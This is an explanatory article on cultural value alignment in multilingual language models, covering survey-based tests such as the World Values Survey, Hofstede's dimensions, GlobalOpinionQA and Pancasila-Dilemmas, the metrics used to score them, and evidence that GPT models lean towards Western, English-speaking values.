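# Aligning multilingual language models with the values of different cultures

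## What does it mean to align a language model with a culture's values?

Cultural value alignment means making the values that a language model expresses match those of a specific cultural population, such as Indonesians. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and they reply to text in dozens of languages. Many people ask them for personal advice, which always rests on some view of what matters in life. Researchers in this field study whose view the advice reflects and how far developers can change it.

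Gareth Barkin, an anthropologist who has studied Indonesia for more than 30 years, describes one such exchange in The Jakarta Post. A friend in Indonesia had asked ChatGPT in Indonesian how to handle a difficult family dispute. ChatGPT replied in flawless Indonesian, advising him to put his own preferences first, speak directly, and consider cutting off relatives who did not respect his boundaries. Barkin saw American assumptions in this advice, since Indonesian social life tends to give more weight to consensus, harmony and the family as a whole. He heard the story second-hand and gives no transcript or model version, so it illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is.

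### How values get into a model's answers

Developers make a language model in two stages, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, they feed an enormous amount of text to a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. A program repeatedly adjusts those numbers so that the network gets better at predicting the next word. The text already contains values, even though nobody writes any into the network at this stage. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (Johnson, Panai and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from Australia. Australians call people who amass fame or fortune "tall poppies", and usually add that they should be cut down to everyone else's level. A network that has learned how Australians continue a sentence about tall poppies has also picked up an attitude to success.

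A pretrained network only continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. In post-training, developers teach it to answer by training it first on examples of instructions with good replies (instruction tuning), and then on human judgements about which of two replies is better (learning from human preferences). These judgements reflect the raters' values too. A rater who admires frankness will prefer the reply that recommends a frank talk with one's father, and training on that preference makes the network slightly more likely to give such advice.

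Some questions, such as which island Jakarta is on, leave little room for values to affect the answer. A question about a family quarrel leaves more, because any usable reply has to rank one good above another. *Pancasila-Dilemmas* (Supryadi, Irfan and colleagues, 2026) builds a test from 1,834 dilemmas of this kind, drawn from Indonesian news reports, each with four possible responses and no correct one. It sorts the responses using a scheme from management research that distinguishes five ways of handling conflict: competing (enforcing a rule), accommodating (giving way out of empathy), avoiding (bypassing the conflict), collaborating (looking for a solution that serves both sides) and compromising (meeting in the middle). The advice to Barkin's friend leaned towards competing, but advice to accommodate would also have ranked one good above another.

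A model's default values are the ones it expresses when the prompt names no country, culture or persona. In many studies, these values are closest to those of Western, English-speaking populations.

### Recalling facts, predicting values and giving advice

When people complain that a model "does not understand" a culture, they may mean that it cannot recall facts about the culture, predict what its people value, or give advice that follows those values. A model can have one of these abilities without the others.

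Barkin tested recall with the Indonesian word *malu*. Dictionaries translate it as "shame" or "embarrassment", but anthropologists describe something closer to a shared awareness of one's place among other people. A person may feel malu after speaking out of turn in front of elders, or when a relative's behaviour reflects badly on the household. Barkin asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to define the word, and all three definitions included this social side. In the family dispute, recall would mean being able to state that Indonesians often expect relatives to work towards consensus.

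Prediction concerns what people would actually choose, such as whether most Indonesians in the friend's position would confront their relatives or let the matter rest. Supryadi and colleagues put their dilemmas to 185 Indonesians, with five people answering each question, and then to 50 models. One version of the prompt told the model to answer as an Indonesian citizen guided by Pancasila, the five principles of the Indonesian state ideology: belief in one God, humanity, national unity, democracy and social justice. With that prompt, the best models picked the most common human answer in about 72 percent of the dilemmas, although the Indonesians often disagreed with one another. A model can score well on this test without favoring those answers itself.

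The friend needed advice, and a reply in keeping with the values Barkin describes might have started by considering the peace of the household and suggested going through a relative whom both sides respect. The malu test shows how a model can recall a fact and then give advice that ignores it. When Barkin used the word in a scenario without asking for a definition, all three systems treated malu as a private emotion. According to the University of Puget Sound, where he teaches, they then offered individualistic advice on overcoming the feeling. His published account gives examples but no counts, though larger tests suggest the same pattern.

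*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman et al., 2026) introduces 9,261 scenarios based on published profiles of 75 countries. In one Indonesian scenario, a guest gives the host a wrapped present at a birthday party, and the documented custom is to open it later. Three openly available models of modest size responded to each scenario twice, first by choosing between two behaviours and then by writing advice freely. When the prompt named the country, they chose the documented behaviour in 76 to 87 percent of cases and recommended it in 58 to 75 percent of their free answers. Part of that gap comes from the format, because random guessing gets half of the two-option questions right but doesn't help in free writing.

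Prompts that stated the relevant value but left out the country give a cleaner comparison. With these prompts, Google's Gemma-3-12B picked the fitting behaviour 94 percent of the time but produced it in only 61 percent of its free answers. Lucky guesses can't explain so large a difference. Arif and colleagues interpret this to mean that a value specifies what matters in a situation but not what to do about it.

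In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues found a related gap. Models often give English-centred answers in other languages, but they do much better when the prompt spells out the cultural context. This closely fits the experience of the friend, who, as far as Barkin reports, had supplied only the language.

Supryadi and colleagues also removed the answer options and asked models to respond freely as Pancasila-minded citizens. For most models, the great majority of replies recommended collaborating, often more than three quarters. Indonesians favoured collaborating too, but they chose the other four approaches far more often than the models did. The comparison is loose, since the Indonesians picked from a list and the models wrote their own answers. Still, the models' error is the opposite of the one in Barkin's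 story, since they underrepresented people who insist on a rule or walk away.

### What stands in for a culture

To compare a model's values with a culture's, a researcher first has to decide what the culture is. Anthropologists have argued over the term for more than a century, and *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) traces the main developments. In 1911, Franz Boas rejected ranking cultures and describing each as a list of traits. In 1973, Clifford Geertz described culture as "webs of significance" that people have spun. On his account, reporting that Indonesians avoid open quarrels is a thin description, and a thick description adds what the quarrel, and the silence after it, mean to the people involved. The sociologist Erving Goffman's work contributed the idea that people perform and negotiate culture in everyday encounters.

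In *Culture is Not Trivia*, Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) use linguistics to give a similar account, in which one person can occupy several cultural roles and every description of a culture is partial. They add that some anthropologists have abandoned the concept of culture because it makes groups look fixed and foreign. Most of these writers could probably accept a loose definition of culture as the meanings, norms and practices that members of a group learn from one another and keep revising.

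A definition like that is hard to turn into a test. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 90 papers on culture and language models and found none that explicitly defined culture. Researchers used cultural proxies, which are observable stand-ins for culture. The proxy was geographical region, often a country, in 37 of the papers, language in 35, and both together in 17. These proxies make large studies possible, but each can misrepresent the culture it stands for.

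Customs can differ within a country. In Aceh, at the northern tip of Sumatra, families hold a pregnancy ceremony called *mee boh kayee* in the third month, while the widely documented Indonesian custom falls in the seventh. *No Shortcuts to Culture*, a 2026 test of Indonesian cultural knowledge, found that models chose an eighth-month ritual for Aceh, and explains this as a probable approximation of the better-known tradition. A model that knew the seventh-month custom perfectly and applied it to an Acehnese family would still have given the wrong answer.

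*CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to train culture-specific models, defined cultures by their main spoken language. It averaged survey answers from Jordan and Iraq to represent "Arabic culture", and from Mexico and Argentina to represent "Spanish culture". An average of two countries may describe neither of them, and it leaves out other speakers of the language, such as Egyptians and Moroccans, or Colombians and Spaniards.

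**Region.** People in Southeast Asia speak more than 1,200 languages (Taipei Times, 2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes two model families from December 2023, SEA-LION and SeaLLM, that each cover several of the region's languages, from Burmese to Vietnamese. Grouping languages this way makes sense for sharing the cost of language technology. But "Southeast Asian" values would have to combine those of mostly Muslim Indonesia, mostly Buddhist Thailand and the mostly Catholic Philippines, and an average answer about religion would fit none of them.

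### Where the human answers come from

Researchers take the human side of the comparison from surveys and theories that social scientists developed long before chatbots. *Cultural Authenticity* (2026) mentions two common choices, the World Values Survey and the framework of the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede.

The World Values Survey (WVS) collects answers from representative national samples about every five years, mostly through interviews. It has run since 1981 and covers 120 countries across seven waves, according to King's College London's *Parenting priorities* (2023). Its topics include family, religion, work, politics and morality. In one item that bears directly on the Indonesian case, respondents say how far they agree that one of their main goals in life has been to make their parents proud, in the wording of IHSN's data catalogue entry, *World Values Survey* (2024). Someone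 who agrees strongly would have reason to hesitate over advice to cut off family members. The item measures an attitude, so a researcher still has to infer what good advice would be.

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed answers to the World Values Survey (WVS) into a chart of societies, the Inglehart–Welzel map. Its vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and draws on questions such as how important God is in the respondent's life. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which give more weight to personal freedom, tolerance and participation. This axis draws on questions such as whether the respondent has signed a petition. Each country is a single point, so researchers can easily plot a model's answers on the same chart and measure their distance from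 any country.

Hofstede worked from questionnaires that IBM employees in dozens of countries filled in around 1970. He and his collaborators eventually described national cultures on six dimensions: power distance (how far people accept unequal power), individualism, masculinity, uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence. A typical item asks how important it is, in an ideal job, to have enough time for personal or home life. Hofstede counted "very important" towards individualism because he read it as a wish for independence from the employer, though a reader might take it for devotion to family. His scores describe countries, and Johnson and colleagues report that he thought a claim about national character must apply to a statistical majority of the population.

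The social psychologist Shalom Schwartz started from individuals. His 1992 theory lists ten basic values and arranges them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Self-direction, for example, is opposite conformity and tradition. ChatGPT's reply to Barkin's friend favored self-direction. Arif and colleagues used a later, more detailed version of the list and phrased the values as plain statements. Their statement for interpersonal conformity is "Avoiding harm or offense to others is important."

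The European Social Survey, which has questioned national samples in Europe every two years since 2002, also measures Schwartz's values. So that respondents don't have to rate abstract words, they read or hear short portraits of imaginary people and rate how much each person resembles them. One portrait describes someone who values tradition and tries to follow the customs handed down by religion or family. The survey doesn't cover Indonesia, so a study that relies on it can compare a model with Swedes or Poles but not with people like Barkin's friend.

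## How is a model's closeness to a culture measured, and how far can the scores be trusted?

Researchers usually measure a model's closeness to a culture by giving it survey questions that people in many countries have already answered, then working out which country's answers the model's replies resemble most. The method is appealing largely because the expensive part, interviewing thousands of people, has already been done.

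### A survey test, step by step

Measuring a model's closeness to a culture starts with choosing questions. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) took its questions from American opinion polls and compared models with 60 demographic groups in the United States. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to countries. Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, contains 2,556 multiple-choice questions, of which 2,203 come from the Global Attitudes surveys of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and 353 from the World Values Survey (WVS). One item asks whether employers should put citizens ahead of immigrants when jobs are scarce. Other tests use far fewer questions. Placing a model on the Inglehart–Welzel map needs only ten, and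 Hofstede's questionnaire has 24.

The researcher then puts each question to the model, usually more than once. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word and normally draws one at random, so the same question can produce "agree" the first time and "disagree" the second. Some researchers ask many times and count the replies. Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, who tested one of the company's own models, recorded the probability of each answer option directly. A shortcut is to take only the most likely answer. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) compared this shortcut with repeated sampling on WVS questions and found that it gives inaccurate estimates of both the average closeness to a population and the spread of answers.

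Next, a program converts the replies into numbers, such as 1 for "agree strongly" and 2 for "agree", but it can't score a refusal. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, found that Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, refused under every wording tested to say whether homosexuality or abortion can be justified. The Inglehart–Welzel map uses both questions, so the researchers could not place the model on it. Leaving those questions out would still give a position, but it would ignore two subjects on which countries differ sharply.

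Finally, the researcher compares the two sets of answers. For each question, Durmus and colleagues took the share of a country's respondents who chose each option and the probability that the model gave to it, and scored the similarity between 0 and 1. A country's overall score is the plain average over all n questions:

S(model, country) = (1/n) × Σ similarity(model's answers to question q, country's answers to question q)

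The test had three versions. With the questions as originally written, the model's answers came closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When the prompt asked how someone from a named country would respond, the answers came closest to those of people in that country. Translating the questions did not have this effect. The model still answered more like Americans than like Russians when it was asked in Russian.

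An average score can hide large errors on individual questions. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of about 1 percent, whereas 41 percent of Americans and 83 percent of Russians chose it. On sex between unmarried adults, about 31 percent of Russians called it morally unacceptable and 42 percent called it acceptable. When answering as a Russian, the model gave those two answers probabilities of 74 percent and 0.5 percent. Its answers had moved toward a stereotype and no longer reflected the disagreement among actual Russians.

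### Three ways to score the gap

The choice of score affects how serious that loss looks. Suppose a question asks people to rate from 1 to 10 how far divorce can be justified, and half of a country answers 1 while the other half answers 10. A model answers 5 half the time and 6 the other half.

The simplest score is the difference of means, the model's average answer compared with the country's by subtraction. If both averages are 5.5, the score is zero. The model then appears to match the country perfectly, even if it never gives an answer that anybody there gave.

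The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that answers would have to travel along the scale to turn one set into the other. Here the people at 1 would move up four points to 5, and the people at 10 would move down four points to 6, so the distance is 4. The largest possible value is 9, for a country where everyone answers 1 and a model that always answers 10. On an ordered scale like this one, a researcher can calculate it from cumulative shares:

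W = Σ |F_model(k) − F_country(k)|, for k = 1 to 9

F(k) is the share of answers at k or below. For the country, it is one half at every k from 1 to 9. For the model, it is zero from 1 to 4, one half at 5, and one from 6 to 9. The two shares therefore differ by one half at eight values of k, and these differences add up to 4.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence ignores distance along the scale. It measures how much a single answer reveals about whether it came from the model or from the country. If P is the country's set of answer shares, Q is the model's and M is the average of the two, then:

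JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

KL(P‖M) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all answers k of P(k) × log₂[P(k)/M(k)]. In the example, each answer is twice as common in its own source as in the mixture. Since log₂ 2 = 1, both KL terms equal 1 and the total is 1, the maximum. Durmus and colleagues used 1 minus the square root of this quantity as their similarity score, so the model would score 0.

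Two more imaginary models show how far the scores can part ways when the country stays the same.

| Model's answers | Difference of means | Wasserstein distance | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half 5, half 6 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Half 2, half 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.31 |

The model that always answers 1 is the worst of the three on the first two scores and the best on the last, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, because half the country also gives that answer. The model that answers 2 or 9 captures the country's division almost exactly, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence gives it the same score as the model that answers in the middle.

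Distributional alignment means matching the spread of answers in a population, not only its average or most common answer, so measuring it requires more than comparing means. The Wasserstein distance suits ordered scales, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence suits options without an order, such as political parties. The choice of measure affects results. In tests on gender attitudes, *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing whether models reasoned before answering brought improvements in the Jensen–Shannon score but not in the Wasserstein distance. It also found that changing the answer format could completely reverse which models looked closest to people.

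### When every country comes out alike

A model can also score close to a country by accident, if it gives middling answers for every country and that country's real scores happen to be near the middle. Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, gave Hofstede's questionnaire to ten models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V2.5. They used cultural prompting, which means telling a model to answer as, or for, a person from a named country or culture. Each model answered as an average person from 20 countries in 20 languages, three times. The models' scores for the countries were close together, near the middle of almost all of Hofstede's dimensions, while the real national scores were much further apart.

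India was the best match by plain distance, but its real scores lie near the global average, so a model that gave the same middling answers for every country would also have matched it well. Sukiennik and colleagues corrected for this with a deviation ratio, which divides a distance from the global average by the distance between the model's answers and the country's real scores. A higher ratio means better alignment. The United States scored 1.99, far ahead of Germany at 1.13. Indonesia scored 0.76, and Bangladesh came last at 0.59.

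The paper defines the numerator of that ratio inconsistently. Its formula uses the distance between the country's real scores and the global average, but its text describes the distance between the model's answers and the global average. Under the formula, a model that always gave the true global average would score 1 for every country, because the two distances would be equal. Fifteen of the 20 countries fell below 1, which would mean that the models' answers for them were less accurate than the global average itself. Under the text's definition, the same model would score 0, and a ratio below 1 would mean only that the models' answers were further from the country's real scores than from the global average. The United States stands out from the other 19 countries under either definition.

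### Do the answers hold still?

All of these scores assume that a model has values that a test can detect. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) split this assumption into three parts and examined them in five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The first part, stability, is that trivial changes to a test don't change its result. The second, extrapolability, is that a model's closeness to a culture on a few issues predicts its closeness on others. The third, steerability, is that prompting can reliably make a model answer like a given population.

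One test of stability used 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions with four-step answer scales. It varied only whether the options ran from most to least or from least to most, and whether the model replied with a number or with the words. With all answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the human data. Reversing the options could therefore shift a model's answers by more than the typical distance between a country and the international average.

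They also looked for values in the models' behaviour by having them judge job applicants. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters in pairs that leaned towards opposite ends of a Hofstede dimension, such as individualism and collectivism, with 100 pairs for each of the six dimensions. Asking a model to explain itself before rating the letters changed its preference between long-term and short-term orientation with an effect size of 0.77, but the effect on power distance was only 0.02. Switching between four, five and six answer options always had effects below 0.1. Telling the model to act as a job applicant or a career coach rather than a hiring manager had effects of up to 0.37. This is weaker evidence of instability than the result from the reversed lists, because a coach and an employer may have good reasons to prefer different letters.

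Khan and colleagues tested extrapolability by having the models fill in Hofstede's questionnaire on behalf of 65 countries. They sorted the countries into clusters using all six dimensions, then again using every smaller set of dimensions. They compared the results using the adjusted Rand index, on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means identical clusters. With only a few dimensions, agreement stayed near chance. It passed 0.8 when most were included, though some rise was inevitable because the smaller sets are parts of the full one. The real national scores showed much the same pattern. Knowing that a model resembles Japan on individualism would therefore do little to help predict whether it resembles Japan in other ways, but the same would be true of another country.

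To test steerability, the researchers asked the models to answer GlobalOpinionQA questions as people from 15 countries. With a prompt taken from earlier research, the average distance between model and human answers was 6.14 times the average distance between the human populations. A prompt tuned by software on half of the questions lowered the ratio to 1.94. Even then, a model told to answer as a Nigerian or Japanese person was, on average, further from that population's answers than people from another country were. Some of the gap probably comes from comparing single answers with national averages, since on a four-step scale even the nearest option can miss an average by up to 0.17. Rounding errors of that size are much too small to produce a sixfold ratio.

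This result is compatible with the earlier finding that naming a country moved a model's answers closest to that country's, because Durmus and colleagues measured which country the model most resembled, while Khan and colleagues measured how close the resemblance was. A model told to answer as a Russian may resemble Russians more than it resembles any other nationality, even if Brazilians resemble Russians more than the model does.

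Khan and colleagues ended by showing how a test can create a preference. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality, using questions that forced the model to choose between two outcomes. When Khan and colleagues offered a neutral option, GPT-4o took it in every comparison among 11 countries. When they removed it, a ranking of countries reappeared. This shows that the published ranking depended on the format. It does not prove that the model is impartial, since developers may have trained it to avoid this kind of comparison. Khan and colleagues recommended that researchers register their methods in advance and invite others to try to break their results. They did not conclude that cultural tests are fundamentally invalid.

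### Separating noise from signal

Nguyen and Ahmad put a number on the instability. They asked twelve models the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, using 30 versions of the instructions in a neutral, friendly or combative tone, and repeated one version ten times to capture random variation. For each model and question they then calculated:

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeats + spread across wordings) / spread between models

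A ratio above 1 means that noise outweighs the differences between models. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of the 117 cases where it could be calculated, and for GPT-4o on six of the ten questions. Tone alone moved one small model, Mistral-7B, by 2.4 units on the map, about as far as some countries are from each other, but it moved another, Qwen2.5-3B, by only 0.11. Two small Qwen models landed above the top of the plotted map, where their coordinates could hardly describe a human society.

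Even so, all ten models with a usable position fell in the self-expression half of the map when the tone was neutral, including those from Chinese developers. The ratio can be high despite this agreement because its denominator measures how much the models differ from one another. If they all lean the same way, the denominator shrinks and the ratio rises, however strong the shared lean. The noise therefore seriously weakens the claim that GPT-4o is closer to Sweden than Claude is, but it weakens the claim that both lean towards self-expression much less.

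### Repairs to the survey method

Sampling more answers from a model averages out the noise from random draws, but it doesn't remove the effect of a question's wording, which influences every answer. In 2022, Google's LaMDA gave different answers about family depending on whether the question used the word "important", "not important" or "unimportant". To address this problem, *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) introduces a benchmark that asks a model several paraphrases of each World Values Survey (WVS) question, averages the results, and compares the whole distribution of answers with each country's.

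Consistency checks show that a model's answers can also depend on the order of the options and the language of the question. *Whose Norms?* (2026) showed models each question twice, with the culturally expected answer first as option A and then as option B, and found several models sensitive to the position. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) explains that averaging over both orders can hide this sensitivity, because a model that always picks the first option will look evenly divided. The same paper reran 18 value dilemmas on eight models in English instead of Korean. The probability of a given choice moved by 0.20 on average, and between two and six dilemmas flipped. A result in one language therefore doesn't establish a model's values in general.

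Some researchers would drop fixed options, because most people ask chatbots for advice in their own words. *GYROval* (2026) summarises the mixed evidence on whether this makes the measured alignment stronger or weaker. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that once they corrected for the order and labels of the options, models' choices became closer to random. Kabir and colleagues found that cultural effects grew stronger when they removed the fixed options, while Moore and colleagues found fairly consistent answers in both formats. Open answers also add a new source of error, because a person, or often another model, has to decide what value each answer expresses.

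### Are the human scores comparable?

These repairs concern the model's side of the comparison, but the human survey scores may also be hard to compare across countries. A scale has what survey researchers call measurement invariance if its questions relate to the underlying value in the same way in every country. Without it, people in two countries can hold the same value but get different scores, or hold different values but get the same score. For instance, signing a petition is ordinary in one country and dangerous in another, so a low rate of signing may reflect fear of the police instead of weak self-expression values.

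The political scientists José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested the WVS value scales for invariance in a 2016 article in *Comparative Political Studies*. They found that the scales do not mean the same thing across most of the countries surveyed, and that comparisons are safest within a small group of rich democracies. Welzel and Inglehart replied in the same journal that such tests set the wrong standard. In their view, the national averages are valid because they predict other things the theory links to them, such as how democratic a country is.

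Their defence may work for nations, but it is harder to apply to language models, which have no political institutions for their scores to predict. Some evidence also suggests that answers to different questions are not related in models as they are in people. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* compared how answers to different WVS items correlate among Americans and in two families of models, Llama 3 and Mistral. The models' patterns were simpler and more predictable, with overly consistent answers about cultural identity and national pride. So a model and a country can have the same position on the map for different reasons. Comparing single questions, as GlobalOpinionQA does, avoids combining unlike items into one scale, although people in two countries may still read the same question differently.

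Contamination could also distort the scores, because questionnaires, national results and cultural maps from the WVS are freely available online and developers may have included them in a model's training text. A model that answers like Indonesians when told to might be recalling a published table. The risk is greatest in tests of cultural prompting, where the country's name is a cue for recall. It is smaller when the prompt names no country, because nothing obvious would lead the model to reproduce one nation's results. Outsiders rarely know what a developer trained on, so the size of the effect is hard to establish. New questions would reduce the risk for as long as the human answers to them stay unpublished.

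### From questionnaires to local dilemmas

Pancasila-Dilemmas, the Indonesian test introduced earlier, uses this approach. Supryadi and colleagues began with 279,362 headlines that the news site Kompas published in 2024. Removing near-duplicates left 9,155. GPT-4o picked out 2,075 stories with a dilemma from these and drafted the questions and possible responses. Two Indonesian doctoral students checked the results, rejecting 241 and correcting 121. The situations are therefore local, but an American model selected them and may have left out responses that an Indonesian writer would have thought of.

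Besides counting matches with the most common human answer, Supryadi and colleagues calculated a probabilistic match score, which gives partial credit equal to the share of people who chose the same option as the model. If three of the five respondents say they would report a neighbour to the village head, a model that gives the same answer scores 0.6, and a model that gives an answer only one respondent chose scores 0.2.

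A model that always chose the most common answer would average 0.616, which Supryadi and colleagues call the human baseline. The best model, GPT-5.4, reached 0.515 when the prompt did not mention Pancasila, and they read this as a substantial misalignment with Indonesian preferences. But 0.616 is the highest possible average, and a typical Indonesian would score lower. Agreement among the respondents was low, with a Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) between 0.17 and 0.19. With four options, this implies that two randomly chosen respondents gave the same answer only about 40 percent of the time. An individual Indonesian, scored against the other four people who answered the question, would therefore average around 0.4, below GPT-5.4.

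The partial-credit score also does not reward distributional alignment, even though Supryadi and colleagues present it as a comparison with the whole range of human opinion. Each model gives one answer per dilemma and scores highest by always choosing the most common human answer. With five people per question, that answer often comes from just three of them, and another five might have produced a different majority. The comparisons within the test are more informative. Models did best on dilemmas about democracy and generally worst on those about religion and national unity, although only 92 of the questions concern religion. Telling the models to answer as a Pancasila-minded citizen raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 0.425 to 0.504 but slightly lowered GPT-5.4's.

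*Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) moves further away from surveys. Its 4,750 question-and-answer pairs in 14 languages test whether a model can judge the values in someone else's text. Annotators first decide whether an issue has an accepted answer or leaves room for reasonable disagreement. On a disputed issue, an answer fails if it leaves out important viewpoints or pushes one side. The test therefore doesn't treat the majority view as correct where people disagree, but it also doesn't measure how close a model is to any particular population.

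*Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* examined 20 culture benchmarks and sorted them by whether they treat culture as knowledge that a model can recall, preferences that a survey can collect, behaviour that people adapt to a situation, or a source of stereotypes. Most of the prominent benchmarks treat it as knowledge or preferences. The paper also lists six recurring faults in how the benchmarks are designed. Designers draw on online sources dominated by Western, urban users, equate countries with cultures, and treat a few annotators as representative of a whole people. They also reduce moral judgement to rating scales, assume agreement where people disagree, and present situations without their context.

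Pancasila-Dilemmas avoids some of these faults. It starts from Indonesian news, and it keeps the split among respondents instead of discarding the minority. But it still treats Indonesia as one culture, and its scenarios average about 35 words. That is enough to describe two neighbours quarrelling over a mosque loudspeaker, but not to include details that might decide an Indonesian's judgment, such as how long the neighbours have known each other, which of them is older, or who is listening.

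The paper recommends that social scientists help lead a test from start to finish and that communities identify the disagreements that matter. It also calls for studying how models behave in longer, more realistic interactions. Anthropologists have a formal tool for part of this work, cultural consensus theory, which uses patterns of agreement to estimate whether a group shares one set of answers. A test built from months of observation in one Acehnese district could show whether a model's advice makes sense there, but its result would be hard to compare with a score for Java, and even harder to compare with one for Sweden. Surveys remain popular because their designers accepted a less detailed account of culture so that they could ask everyone the same questions.

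## Do language models default to Western, English-speaking values?

In most survey tests, a language model's default answers are closer to those of people in rich Western countries than to those of people in Africa or the Middle East. The most extensive evidence is for the GPT models that OpenAI released between 2020 and 2024. Tests of newer models, and of models built in China, mostly agree, though some find that a model's answers resemble those of people in the country where it was built. Calling a model's values "Western" also combines several claims that aren't always all true.

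The first signs of this default appeared before ChatGPT was released. In 2022, Johnson and colleagues gave GPT-3 value-laden texts from several countries and checked whether its output preserved their values. When a text conflicted with majority opinion in the United States, the output sometimes moved toward the American view. A year later, Wang, Jiao and colleagues reported in *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving* that GPT models often answered questions asked in other languages with material from English-speaking culture. This happened with holidays and songs as well as values and opinions.

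### Five GPT models on the cultural map

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023; final version in *PNAS Nexus*, 2024) placed GPT-3, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o on the Inglehart–Welzel map. It also placed 107 countries and territories on the map, using combined data from the World Values Survey (WVS) and the European Values Study, which asks the same questions.

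Each model answered the ten questions behind the map. A program can't literally answer some of them, such as how proud it is of its nationality. One prompt told the model that it was "an average human being", and nine others used similar phrases, such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen". The researchers averaged each model's position over all ten wordings, except for GPT-3, which OpenAI withdrew before they could try more than one.

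GPT-4o was closest to Finland (0.20 units away on the map), Andorra (0.21) and the Netherlands (0.45). GPT-4-turbo was closest to the Netherlands, Switzerland and Iceland, and GPT-3.5-turbo to Sweden, Norway and Denmark. GPT-4 was not as close to any country, and its nearest were Australia (0.86), Iceland and New Zealand. Jordan was the farthest country from all four models, at 4.10 to 5.14 units, and other distant countries included Libya, Tunisia and Ghana. The United States was not among the three nearest countries for any of the models.

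The wording of the prompt complicates the interpretation, because "an average human being" is already a minimal persona. Most people live outside rich Western countries, so a model that accurately imitated an average human being would not be positioned next to Finland. GPT-4o's position could reflect either the values it expresses by default or a mistaken picture of what people in general are like, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

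All five GPT models leaned toward self-expression values by similar amounts, but they varied more on the axis from traditional to secular-rational values. Tao and colleagues describe GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o as more secular, GPT-3 and GPT-4 as close to the global average, and GPT-4-turbo as more traditional. The description of GPT-4-turbo is puzzling given the distances they report. GPT-4-turbo was 0.21 from the Netherlands and GPT-4o was 0.45 from it, so the two models can be at most 0.66 apart, which is a small gap on a map where GPT-4o and Jordan are more than 4 units apart.

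The researchers then tried cultural prompting, telling each model that it was an average person born and living in a particular country. They checked whether its answers moved closer to that country's position.

| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Reduction | Countries that came closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 12% | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 16% | 72.6% |
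| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 39% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 35% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 35% | 71.0% |

The paper's summary reports that the answers came closer for 71 to 81 percent of countries with the three later models, but this share doesn't measure how far the answers moved. GPT-3's answers came closer for a larger share of countries than GPT-4o's, although its average distance fell by only about a third as much.

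The averages also hide some large failures. Naming Jordan cut GPT-4o's distance from 4.10 to 0.36, but naming Finland raised it from 0.20 to 2.43. Luxembourg, Andorra and Switzerland, which had also been close by default, ended more than 2 units away, and Taiwan's distance rose from 2.40 to 3.94. GPT-4o's answers moved away from those of Finns when the prompt named Finland, so its close default match did not come from an accurate picture of them.

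### A wider survey and two tests of thinking

Ten questions leave out most of what the World Values Survey covers. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT with 94,278 people in 65 nations on 262 survey variables. It sampled 1,000 GPT answers to each question, roughly the size of a national sample, and treated GPT as another country.

GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay. The next closest group was Canada, Northern Ireland, Great Britain, New Zealand, Australia, Andorra, Germany and the Netherlands. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest. The researchers call the result WEIRD, short for Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic. Joseph Henrich, one of the researchers, had used the term in 2010 to criticise psychologists for drawing conclusions about humanity from unusual societies.

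GPT's answers generally tracked a country's average answers less closely the more culturally distant that country was from the United States. Across the 49 countries with both figures, the correlation between similarity to GPT and a published measure of this distance was −0.70, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Similarity to GPT was more strongly correlated with national income per person and the United Nations' Human Development Index, at 0.85 for each. Its correlation with the share of the population online was 0.69.

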